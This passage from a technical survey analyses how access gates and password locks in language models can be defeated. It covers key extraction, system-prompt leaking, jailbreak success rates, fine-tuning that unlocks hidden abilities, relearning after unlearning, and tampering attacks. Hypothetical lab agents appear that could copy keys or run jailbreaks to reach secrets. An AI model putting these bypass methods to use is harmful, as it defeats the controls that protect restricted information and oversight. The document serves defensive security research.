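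Khilar also found an easy way to defeat the method. Adding a training penalty that suppresses this statistic stopped every recovery, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. The laboratory could protect its own gate in the same way, at least against this method.

Optimisation methods, which adjust a candidate string step by step to elicit the desired output, have a poor record of finding the trigger. Khilar cites a public competition in which they reached a recall of only about 0.16, comparable to sampling sentences at random. However, this result covers only recovery of the planted trigger, and a gate can also open for a string unrelated to its key.

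Cryptographers have designed backdoors for some kinds of network that no efficient auditor can detect from the weights. Khilar notes that these designs assume someone constructs the weights directly. Learned gates instead get their keys through training, and Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that anyone with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that training can install.

A key extracted from a stolen checkpoint also unlocks every other copy with the same gate, so it is risky for the laboratory to reuse a key from one model to the next. An attacker could steal an old research checkpoint from a poorly guarded machine, extract the key, and use it on the newest model through the ordinary interface.

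### Sharing, theft and replacement

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) considers a company that sells access to individual chatbot abilities, such as mathematics or programming. If a password unlocks an ability, one customer can pay for it and give the password to everybody else. The paper judges that four earlier locking schemes fail against this threat, including those of Greenblatt and colleagues, Su and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues (2024), who lock premium features. The problem is inherent in such schemes because the model responds to the password regardless of who typed it.

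He and colleagues also call these schemes vulnerable to brute-force guessing, which is fair for a dictionary word but much less so for ten random tokens. Their own system has no password. The company identifies each customer through its normal login and attaches adapters that make the model refuse whatever that customer hasn't paid for.

Su and colleagues' wake words contain the true owner's name. They think this would prevent unauthorised services, because anyone who built one on stolen access would have to keep invoking that name. But the thief's software could insert the wake word into each request without the thief's customers ever seeing it.

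SudoLM has one key for all authorised users. If a dozen researchers at the laboratory hold the key and secret A turns up at a competitor, the laboratory can't tell from the model whose copy leaked. A server log could record which account sent each request, but then the ordinary login identifies the user and the key adds nothing. Separate keys for each researcher would make leaks easier to trace, but the laboratory would have to train every new key into the model.

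Replacing a key is much harder than changing a password. When a researcher leaves, the laboratory has to retrain the model, test it again and replace every deployed copy. Any copy someone has already taken will still accept the old key. Training a new key into the gated model may not remove the old one. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, found that backdoors survived standard safety training intended to remove unwanted behaviour. Starting again from a checkpoint saved before the gate was added would be safer, if the laboratory still has one.

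Liu and colleagues call for strict key management, but the key is hard to keep in one place because it appears in plain text in the training data, in front of every privileged question that gets a full answer. The engineering agent may have good reason to open the training data, for example to find out why a training job crashed. It could then copy the key without attacking the model.

The key can also leak during use. If the research agent runs on the gated model, its system prompt contains the key the whole time it works. The agent also reads web pages, experiment logs and messages from other agents, any of which may contain an instruction to reveal the system prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) covers 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms. More than 80% of those evaluated leaked their system prompts in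 response to realistic hostile queries. Adding defensive instructions to the prompt gave limited protection, and stronger defences made the applications less useful. The laboratory could filter the key out of the agent's output, but an exact-match filter would miss a key spelled out letter by letter or encoded.

The laboratory could reduce this exposure by running the agent on a model without secrets and letting it send individual questions to the gated model. External software would check the agent's clearance and add the key to each question, so the agent would never receive the key. The gated model would receive the key and the question, but none of the web pages.

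Guessing is the least promising of the four routes against a key of this kind. In published tests, guesses succeeded when the key was a word with synonyms, when it followed a recognisable naming pattern, or when the attacker already had some of its tokens and the gate accepted inexact keys. Only one test has tried blind guesses against a random ten-token key. None opened the gate, but the test used just thirty guesses per model.

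## Do jailbreaks get past the gate without the key?

A jailbreak needs no key. The attacker only has to find a prompt that the gated model answers instead of refusing. Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models to study cases in which such a prompt is very hard to find. In tests by He and colleagues, whose Locket system lets a company sell chatbot abilities separately, published jailbreak methods usually succeeded against similar models.

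### Four attacks on password-locked models

He and colleagues locked three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. They followed Greenblatt and colleagues' method, but trained the models to refuse, rather than answer badly, when the password is missing. Each lock covered one of four abilities: solving mathematics problems, writing SQL database queries, summarising conversations, or answering MMLU exam questions.

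They then ran four attacks without the password, using 1,000 questions for each ability. The many-shot attack puts examples of answered questions in front of the real one. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to begin its reply agreeably. In TAP, a second language model writes attack prompts and refines the promising ones. AutoDAN-Turbo also uses language models and collects strategies that have worked. They assumed the attacker could practise on an exact copy of the locked model, so the results are an upper bound for these methods. The table gives the share of questions on which each attack succeeded.

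| Model | Locked ability | Many-shot | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B-Math | Mathematics | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Math | SQL | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Math | Summaries | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Math | MMLU | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Coder | SQL | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
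| Llama-3-8B | SQL | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | Summaries | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Simple jailbreaks, such as claiming an emergency, did not work, but the best attack on each lock succeeded on at least 68% of the questions. GCG needs a model's weights for its search, but TAP works through prompts alone and still succeeded on 55 to 94% of the questions. The invented laboratory's engineering agent could run an attack like TAP unless something limits or monitors its questions.

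These rates overstate how much knowledge the attacks extracted. He and colleagues counted any response without refusal words such as "sorry" or "unable" as a success, and did not check whether the answer was right. The original DeepSeek-7B-Math solves only 40% of these problems. So even if an attack with a 95% success rate restored the model's full ability, more than half of its successes were probably wrong answers. An attacker can check a mathematical solution, but can't easily tell whether a batch-size trick in the gated model's response is the laboratory's secret A or an invention.

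Simple lies seem to work better against a gate that relies on roles. Almheiri and colleagues began unauthorised requests with misleading phrases, such as a claim to be the chief executive. Their 3-billion-weight Llama classifier rejected 70% of these requests on average, and 87% after training on similar ones. However, it had rejected only 72 to 80% of ordinary requests from people in the wrong role, so the lies may have got few extra requests through.

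### Two locks in one model

The laboratory would need separate locks for A and B. He and colleagues tried locking mathematics and SQL together in DeepSeek-7B-Math. Without any password or attack, the model scored 0.35 on mathematics, compared with 0.40 before locking, so the mathematics lock barely worked, although the SQL lock still did. After the team added a third lock, on summaries, the mathematics score was 0.26. They suggest the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training for one task overwrites what the model learned for another.

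Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem. Its mathematics and SQL locks both held when combined, but locking mathematics alone reduced its SQL score from 0.88 to 0.01 and its MMLU score from 0.67 to 0.06. The model had presumably learned to refuse almost everything. A gate around A could likewise make the model useless for ordinary questions about training.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) hardened the password lock with circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal activations leading to an unwanted answer. They say this version resists even jailbreaks optimised against the locked model itself, but give no attack success rates for it. They tested it with plain questions. When only mathematics was locked, the model scored 0 on mathematics and its SQL and summaries were unharmed, but its MMLU score fell from 0.53 to 0.38. When mathematics and SQL were both locked, it still scored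 0.38 on mathematics and 0.47 on SQL. The hardened version may therefore protect a single ability well, but in this test it did not fully block two, even without a jailbreak.

### Training the refusal under attack

Locket replaces the password with refusal adapters that external software attaches according to the customer's account. It trains one adapter for each ability on sale and keeps the base model frozen.

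The refusals owe their strength to latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's activations directly during training. Let $x$ be a question about a locked ability, $c$ the refusal, $r$ the useful answer, and $\delta$ a change added to the activations. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(c,r;\delta)=-\log \pi(c\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-\pi(r\mid x,\delta)\big),$$

where $\pi(c\mid x,\delta)$ is the probability of the refusal when the model processes $x$ with the change $\delta$. The loss is low when the refusal is likely and the useful answer unlikely.

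Each training step first holds the weights fixed and searches, within a size limit, for the $\delta$ that most favours the useful answer over the refusal. It then keeps this $\delta$ in place and adjusts the adapter to lower the loss, so that the model refuses anyway. Suppose the search cuts the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.2. The first term of the loss rises from 0.01 to 1.6, and training changes the adapter until refusal is likely again under the same $\delta$. A second loss keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions close to those of the frozen original.

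Training a model to refuse even when its activations are changed should help against jailbreaks, because a prompt can only affect the output by changing the activations. If the model refuses under every change up to a certain size, it should also refuse any prompt whose effect stays within that size. The training can't guarantee this, because it tries a limited number of changes at only a few layers. A prompt might also shift the activations further than the limit.

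A customer may lack access to several abilities at once, so the software adds together the adapters that block them. At first, the combined adapters were so strong that the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". He et al. fixed this by capping how much the sum can amplify any activation, with the cap based on the strongest single adapter.

The same four attacks succeeded against Locket on at most 5% of questions, for every model and ability in the table. Locked abilities scored 0 on plain questions, and the other abilities lost at most 7%. A model with six or seven abilities locked, including several overlapping subjects from MMLU, correctly answered up to 12% of plain questions about a locked subject.

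The comparison with password locks isn't quite fair, because the password-locked models had no adversarial training. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of this training from the effect of replacing passwords with adapters. He et al. consider adding adversarial training to password locks but reject it because users could still extract and share the passwords, and the company would have to retrain the model for each new client and ability. Neither reason implies that jailbreaks would still work. A learned gate with a key might resist them just as well if its owner trained it this way.

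Even 5% would be too much for a secret like A if an attacker can keep rephrasing the question. The base model also still contains the knowledge, because paying customers need it. Locket's base model answers unless an adapter is attached, so a software error that fails to attach one would expose the knowledge. SudoLM instead refuses when the key is missing.

He et al. exclude attackers who can change the weights from their threat model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) argues that password locks are vulnerable to fine-tuning because the credential is part of the input. Locket has no such credential, but anyone who steals its base model can run it without the adapters.

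### Secrets in the prompt

Published tests on larger commercial models mostly concern secrets in the prompt. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced PasswordEval, a test with 500 scenarios. In each one, the system prompt contains a confidential fact, a password, and an instruction to reveal the fact only to users who give the password. Each scenario has two user requests, only one of which includes the password.

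Sam and colleagues then repeated the requests inside a jailbreak template, a fixed text that pressures the model to ignore its rules. The table gives percentages for six of their twelve models. A correct refusal reveals neither the fact nor the password.

| Model | Correct refusals, plain | Correct refusals, template | Rightful requests answered, plain | Rightful requests answered, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
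| Llama-3 8B | 99.4 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 94.4 | 15.0 | 92.6 | 90.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100 | 40.4 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99.8 | 97.8 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 83.4 | 37.8 |
| o3 | 100 | 100 | 90.2 | 90.2 |

Perfect scores on plain requests did not reliably predict how models handled the jailbreak template. Gemini-2.5-Flash refused every plain request without the password, but only 40.4% of those in the template. GPT-4o kept refusing, but it also turned away most users who had the right password. Sam and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained its models to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak. Only o3 did equally well with and without the template, and it still failed about one in ten requests that had the right password.

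The fixed template usually worked better than prompts from automated searches. Sam and colleagues ran two search methods, GCG and PAIR, against Llama-3 8B and reused the prompts on the other models. Qwen-3 14B correctly refused 92.2% of the GCG prompts and 75.6% of the PAIR prompts. Prompts optimised separately for each model might have worked better.

Letting models reason before they answer did not reliably help. It reduced Qwen-3 8B's performance, and Gemini-2.5-Flash often included the password in the published summary of its reasoning even when its final answer revealed nothing. This matters to the laboratory if its agents' reasoning goes into logs that other agents can read. Sam and colleagues recommend checking passwords with external tools, and perhaps giving the model no access to the confidential information.

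The laboratory can't use PasswordEval to judge how well a learned gate would hold, because its secrets are in the prompt, not the weights. The models received the rule as an instruction, and training them on the particular secret might make them refuse more firmly. The prompt also contained the password, so a model could leak it directly, as Qwen-3 4B did in 36% of plain requests. With a learned gate, an uncleared user's prompt doesn't contain the key.

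Newer models are much better at resisting direct attempts to override their instructions, at least in their developer's tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in an August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker. Instructions hidden in web pages, emails or files succeeded more often, in 3.77% of cases.

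*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) measures whether a model leaks a secret at all, rather than how often, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the low figure. Each model gets a meaningless secret string in its system prompt with an order to protect it, and counts as captured if it reveals the string in at least one conversation. A model that fails on only 0.05% of attempts could still be captured, since an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 1,400 attempts, if the attempts were independent. A model that escapes capture has only withstood the techniques that the attacker tried.

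*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) distinguishes between overriding instructions, bypassing safety restrictions and extracting hidden prompts, and notes that success at one does not show that an attack will succeed at another. None of these 2026 figures measures whether a model would release a secret that it learned in training.

### Can any answer be prompted out?

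*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) offers a mathematical argument that such attacks will always be possible. Its theorem needs stronger premises than the common summary suggests, which is that a prompt can bring out any answer that has a non-zero probability.

It starts by treating the model as a mixture of two sources of text. One source, $P_-$, behaves badly and the other, $P_+$, behaves well:

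$$P(s)=\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s).$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability of a text $s$, and $\alpha$ is the share of the badly behaved source before any prompt. The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be above zero, however small. For a gated model, $P_-$ would be a source that answers restricted questions without the key, and $P_+$ one that refuses them.

A prompt changes the balance between the two. After the model reads $s$, the odds in favour of $P_-$ are

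$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A text that is much more likely to come from $P_-$ therefore shifts the model towards $P_-$. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two sources stay distinguishable as the text grows, so that each further sentence from $P_-$ multiplies these odds by at least $e^{\beta}$ on average, for some fixed $\beta>0$. They also assume that $P_-$ behaves badly after any prompt, meaning that its average score never exceeds some negative number $\gamma$ on a scale from −1 (worst behaviour) to +1 (best).

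If all this holds, a prompt exists that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, for any small margin $\epsilon$. It needs at most about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this comes to 3.5, so four sentences are enough. Reducing $\alpha$ to one in a trillion only raises the number to seven. Fixed protective instructions at the start of the prompt increase the required length in proportion to their own length. Generating 1,000 answers and showing only the best-behaved one adds less than a sentence and a half in this example.

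Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the version of Llama 2 13B that Meta trained to be helpful and harmless. They could not extract a real $P_-$ from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text as prompts. After about three sentences of this text, the original model began to behave badly too, roughly as predicted. A protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. But the behaviours were general attitudes, such as disagreeableness, and a secret differs from an attitude in ways that affect the theory's premises.

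An attacker can't necessarily learn a secret just because the model gives it a non-zero probability. Even a separate model that never learned the secret gives some probability to "double the batch size" and some to "halve it". A prompt can make it print either sentence, but the attacker still won't know which is true. The argument from non-zero probability threatens the secret only if some part of the model reliably favours the true version. A gated model plausibly has such a part, because it has to give the correct answer when the key is present.

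A gated model always has at least one opening prompt, because the key is one. The gate's safety depends on how hard it is to find an opening prompt without the key, and proving that one exists does not show how hard that is. The proof relies on sampling text from $P_-$, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge is not available in real applications. Their substitute for $P_-$ was easy to make, because anyone can collect examples of disagreeable text, but an attacker who wanted to train a substitute that reveals A would already need A.

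Whether the two sources stay distinguishable depends on the size of the secret. If the lock covers mathematics, an unlocked model could produce countless solved problems that a refusing one would not, so a long prompt can keep shifting the odds. The many-shot attack resembles this process, and its success rates of 0.12 to 0.92 are compatible with the theory. For A, the two sources differ only on questions about one sentence, and the true text that distinguishes them contains the secret. Invented answers might work instead, since a refusing source would rarely write any answer, but Wolf and colleagues did not test this. If extra sentences stop shifting the odds, the theorem's limit on prompt length no longer applies.

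The theorem also assumes the attacker can send any text to a model with fixed weights. Adversarial training doesn't exempt Locket from the theorem, because the model's weights are fixed once the adapters are in place, and training may have made $P_-$ very unlikely without removing it. External software can limit prompt length or suspend an account after repeated refusals, and Wolf and colleagues suggest length limits could help in theory. They also recommend controlling the model's activations while it answers, which their analysis does not cover.

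## How little fine-tuning opens the gate?

An attacker who can fine-tune a gated model may need only a few examples of the locked behaviour, with no key attached, to make the model show that behaviour to everyone. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on their password-locked models and found that one example was often enough.

### Unlocking without the password

The team took the role of an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding an ability. They knew which task the model was doing badly and had good answers to some problems of that kind, but did not use the password. They used 40% of the problems to build each lock, another 30% for demonstrations, and a further 20% for testing, so a model could not do well on the test by memorising answers.

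| Task | Locked model | Model imitated without the password | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions | One often restored most of the ability |
| Mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions | One often restored most of the ability |
| Explaining errors in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations | Fast gains, but well short of the level with the password |
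| MMLU exam questions | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers | A few hundred needed |

Outside MMLU, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. A locked model can already answer well or badly, and training only has to make it answer well. A whole program gives plenty of evidence about which the trainer wants, but an MMLU answer gives little because it is a single letter that a weak model would guess correctly a quarter of the time. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly suggest that multiple-choice examples are less informative and easier to memorise. SudoLM's gate probably resembles the programming case, since a refusal and a full answer differ from the first word.

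The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B itself but often stayed far below their own performance with the password, however many answers they trained on. Even training on the deliberately weak answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks, so fine-tuning can weaken a lock slightly even when the data contains no good answers.

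An attacker who has no demonstrations but can recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those that score well. In one version, the team ran 50 rounds, each time training the model on the best 64 of 640 answers it had written. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors. It worked less well for mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely solves a problem, which left few good answers to reward. A gate that refuses every question would cause the same difficulty. The team found that a little training on mediocre answers beforehand made reinforcement learning much more effective.

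Locks added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to open. To check this, the team trained small models of 18 million weights to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but a small number of examples was still enough to unlock all of them.

### One compartment can open another

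For an organisation with several compartments, the most important result is that fine-tuning on one domain can unlock others. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as one group of MMLU subjects, and then tested the other domains. These usually improved about as much as if the demonstrations had covered every domain, although among the MMLU subjects the effect depended on which ones supplied the demonstrations. Training also carried over between programming and mathematics in a model with both abilities locked.

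In the models with one password per domain, unlocking one domain still opened the rest about as much as in models with a single password, even with few demonstrations. The per-domain locks were weaker to begin with, which may explain part of the result. The team suggests that the idea "answer correctly" remains more prominent in the model than "answer correctly in biology", so training on biology strengthens the general version.

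Suppose the invented laboratory's research agent, which has clearance for A but not B, fine-tunes the gated model on questions and answers about A, perhaps to build a better assistant for batch-size experiments. The agent is cleared for all of this data, and a service that vets datasets would find nothing wrong. But the examples show the model giving full answers about a secret without a key, and the model may learn from them to stop withholding secrets in general. It might then answer questions about B.

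The laboratory could require A's key in every training prompt, so that the examples are consistent with the gate. This might preserve the lock on B, but Greenblatt and colleagues did not test it.

### Facts that the attacker cannot demonstrate

All these experiments concern abilities. GPT-4 can demonstrate how to solve a mathematics problem without knowing anything secret, but only someone who already knows A can write a demonstration of it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* argues that SudoLM has the same weakness as password-locked models, but the evidence it cites is Greenblatt and colleagues' work on abilities.

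An attacker can, however, train the model on related facts that they do know and hope that it becomes willing to reveal the others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested exactly this on models that had gone through unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. Their definition of forgetting is close to non-interference. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the model's original weights and $U(\theta)$ its weights after unlearning. The model has forgotten the answer if

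$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In their example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by attack. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn them all. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and asked it about 157 others. Any improvement on the 157 must come from information that was still in the weights. They report

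$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies measured on the 157 facts.

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. The methods were training the model against the facts, training it on wrong answers, and disrupting its activations on the relevant text. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. In one test, it lowered the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of what the model was supposed to forget.

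Even a fully successful method would have a recovery rate above zero, because the questions are multiple choice and a model that knows nothing still gets some right. The team's other dataset consisted of random birth years for invented people, which they taught the model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn. Two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. The third still had a high recovery rate.

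Facts added late are easier to erase, but this doesn't help a laboratory that fine-tunes secrets into a gated model, because the model has to keep them for key holders. Another of Deeb and Roger's experiments is closer to a gate. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers, froze that half, and trained only the second half to hide some birthdays while still answering questions about others. Because the first half was frozen, the hidden birthdays must still have been in the weights. Accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the rest. Retraining on some of the hidden ones quickly raised accuracy on the other hidden ones to 83%, so the hiding no longer worked.

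For the laboratory, the equivalent attacker would know part of B, perhaps from a former employee, and train the gated model on that part to get the rest. If the gate treats all secrets alike, training on A, which the research agent knows, might also work. A is a single sentence, so an attacker with no clearance would have to rely on other secrets or on harmless data. The attacker would also have to decide whether to believe the answer, as with a jailbreak.

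Later experiments mostly confirm that unlearned facts are recoverable, and that the attacker may not need to know any of them. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data restored almost all of the performance that two unlearning methods had removed. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) began with models that scored 0% on the forgotten facts. Training them on 10% or 30% of these facts recovered much of the rest, and training on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, did the same in most of the models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also describes harmless fine-tuning bringing back forgotten content, and notes that a model retrained without that content should ideally not recover it.

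It is less certain why harmless text would do this. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that unlearning may make a model less likely to express its knowledge while leaving intact the part that contains it. Training on related text could then strengthen that part, even if the text contains none of the forgotten material. This explanation covers only knowledge that the model gained through fine-tuning.

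Some newer unlearning methods are harder to reverse. After a model unlearned five topics with the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining it on two of them for 1,000 steps recovered only 9 of 60 answers on the other three. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that Deeb and Roger's attack recovered less from a newer method than from an existing one that had started at almost the same accuracy. These methods may help a laboratory turn a full model into a separate variant for uncleared users, but they don't help it build a gate, because the better they work, the less a key could unlock.

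### Ordinary training can weaken the gate by accident

The engineering agent might open the gate accidentally. Suppose it fine-tunes the gated model to summarise crash reports, using data that contains no secrets, and then offers the resulting model to other agents. No one has published a test of this on SudoLM, but researchers have a good deal of evidence on ordinary safety refusals, which developers also train into a model's weights, often with the same preference method.

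*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training ordinary LoRA adapters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less safe, though harmful training data had a larger effect. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87%. That figure is a worst case, because the recordings had been filtered, presumably to keep those most similar to harmful ones. Randomly chosen data might do less damage.

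The audio models could still detect harmful requests after this training but no longer refused them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly suggests that, in text models, harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that directs harmful requests to a refusal. If a learned gate works this way, the model might still detect that a question is about A and that the key is missing, but answer anyway.

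*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) considers a well-meaning developer who fine-tunes a model, unintentionally removes its safeguards, and then publishes it or offers it as a service. Anyone who can send a prompt can then exploit the mistake, even if they have never trained a model. The laboratory would have to retest the gate after every training run that starts from the gated model, including runs unrelated to the secrets.

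### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have developed many ways to make refusals survive later fine-tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used nine tampering methods on 21 open models. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with such protection. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and convincing help.

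Fine-tuning could bypass the safeguards of every model tested, with worst-case scores above 0.74. The unprotected Llama averaged 0.85 under malicious methods and 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, both with the worst settings the team found. Larger models were no safer. In a preliminary test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples.

The protected version that did best used TAR, a method that simulates tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18%. Only 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced average harm slightly on one and not at all on the other two.

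Some methods do hold against weaker attacks. The team limited the attacker to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful, and tuned each defence against this attack. Booster then reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the attack still scored at least 0.82 against every defence in this comparison. Such a defence could be useful where a provider can cap training, but it offers little against someone who has the weights and can keep trying.

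A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that papers introducing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers put the best methods at several hundred. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material. After an extensive search for good training settings, they recovered as much accuracy by fine-tuning the protected model as by fine-tuning the unprotected one.

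A model defended against fine-tuning can also be open to easier attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines methods that need no training, such as removing the model's internal refusal signal or writing the start of its reply. It proposes training models to resist the first method, but cautions that safeguards remain vulnerable if they leave the harmful knowledge in place. A learned gate always leaves that knowledge in place. Hossain and colleagues did not test models that are safe because they never learned it, such as those trained on filtered data.

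*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* moves the key out of the prompt. The key is a list of component swaps between the model's layers that rearranges about 5% of its weights. During initial training, the model learns general text in both its public and rearranged forms. The developers then teach it the private material only in the rearranged form, with a penalty for changing how the public form behaves. The method can't be added to an existing model, because rearranging the weights of a model that wasn't trained for it destroys what the model has learned.

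The team tested this on secret facts, with an attacker who had the weights but not the key. A model with 180 million weights had memorised 400 invented biographies. The attacker fine-tuned the model's public form on half of them. It learned that half perfectly but recalled none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Two comparison models that had never learned the biographies did the same. Applying part of the key also barely helped until the attacker had more than 90% of it.

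This is the best published result for a gate under fine-tuning, but it comes from only one very small model. The test counted only exact answers, so it could have missed partial knowledge that a multiple-choice test like Deeb and Roger's might have detected. The private training also leaves traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves, though not how it moves them. The team offers no proof of security and did not try a systematic search for the right swaps.

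### Who can train the model

A thief with the weights has the most freedom. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that people with the weights can bypass moderation by changing the model directly. They can also start again from a fresh copy whenever an attempt fails.

Customers of a fine-tuning service have less freedom, since the provider can examine their data and test the tuned model before letting them use it. Examining the data may not be enough, however. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless-looking preference data can make a model comply with more harmful requests, and that commercial services already support this type of training. It recommends testing the model's behaviour after training, and notes that real services may have safeguards it did not study, such as human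 review. A laboratory could ask each tuned model about its secrets before releasing it, but the test would cover only the questions someone thought to include.

Staff and agents who train models as part of their job may face fewer checks than outside customers, so the laboratory should not give the engineering agent access to the gated checkpoint.

People who can only send prompts can't fine-tune the model, and He and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from the threats to Locket for this reason. The closest substitute is to put solved examples in the prompt. This many-shot attack succeeded against Locket on at most 5% of questions. A learned gate is therefore better suited to a chat service for outsiders than to a laboratory whose own agents need to train models.

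## What does a model that never learned the secret guarantee?

The attacks on learned gates work because the secret is somewhere in the weights. They can't extract it from a separate variant, as long as the secret had no influence on that variant's training. But the variant may still read the secret in a file or work it out from public knowledge.

### Why there is nothing to extract

Training is a procedure $T$ that turns certain inputs into weights $\theta$. For the engineering agent's variant,

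$$\theta=T(d_0,c,r).$$

Here $d_0$ is the data that every agent may use, $c$ is the laboratory's choices of architecture and training settings, and $r$ is the random numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data. The restricted material $s$ does not appear, so if the laboratory's secrets had been some other $s'$, training with the same $d_0$, $c$ and $r$ would have produced exactly the same weights.

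An attack is also a procedure, which takes the weights and some input $z$ from the attacker, such as prompts, guessed keys or fine-tuning data, and produces a result $F(\theta,z)$. Since $\theta$ is the same for $s$ and $s'$, so is $F(\theta,z)$, and the attacker can't tell from the result which of the two is the real secret. This holds for any $F$ and any amount of computing power, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no test of a learned gate can do.

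A gated model has weights $\theta=T(d_0,s,c,r)$. A different secret gives different weights, and asking with the key is at least one way to tell them apart. Only the model's trained behaviour protects the secret from people without the key.

Mutual information, which Deeb and Roger used to define forgetting, gives a compact version of the guarantee for the separate variant:

$$I(\theta;s\mid d_0,c)=0.$$

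Someone who already knows $d_0$ and $c$ learns nothing more about $s$ from the weights. The condition after the bar matters because the public data may itself contain clues to the trick.

The argument is only as good as the first formula. The secret can still enter through $c$ or through $d_0$.

### When the training method is the secret

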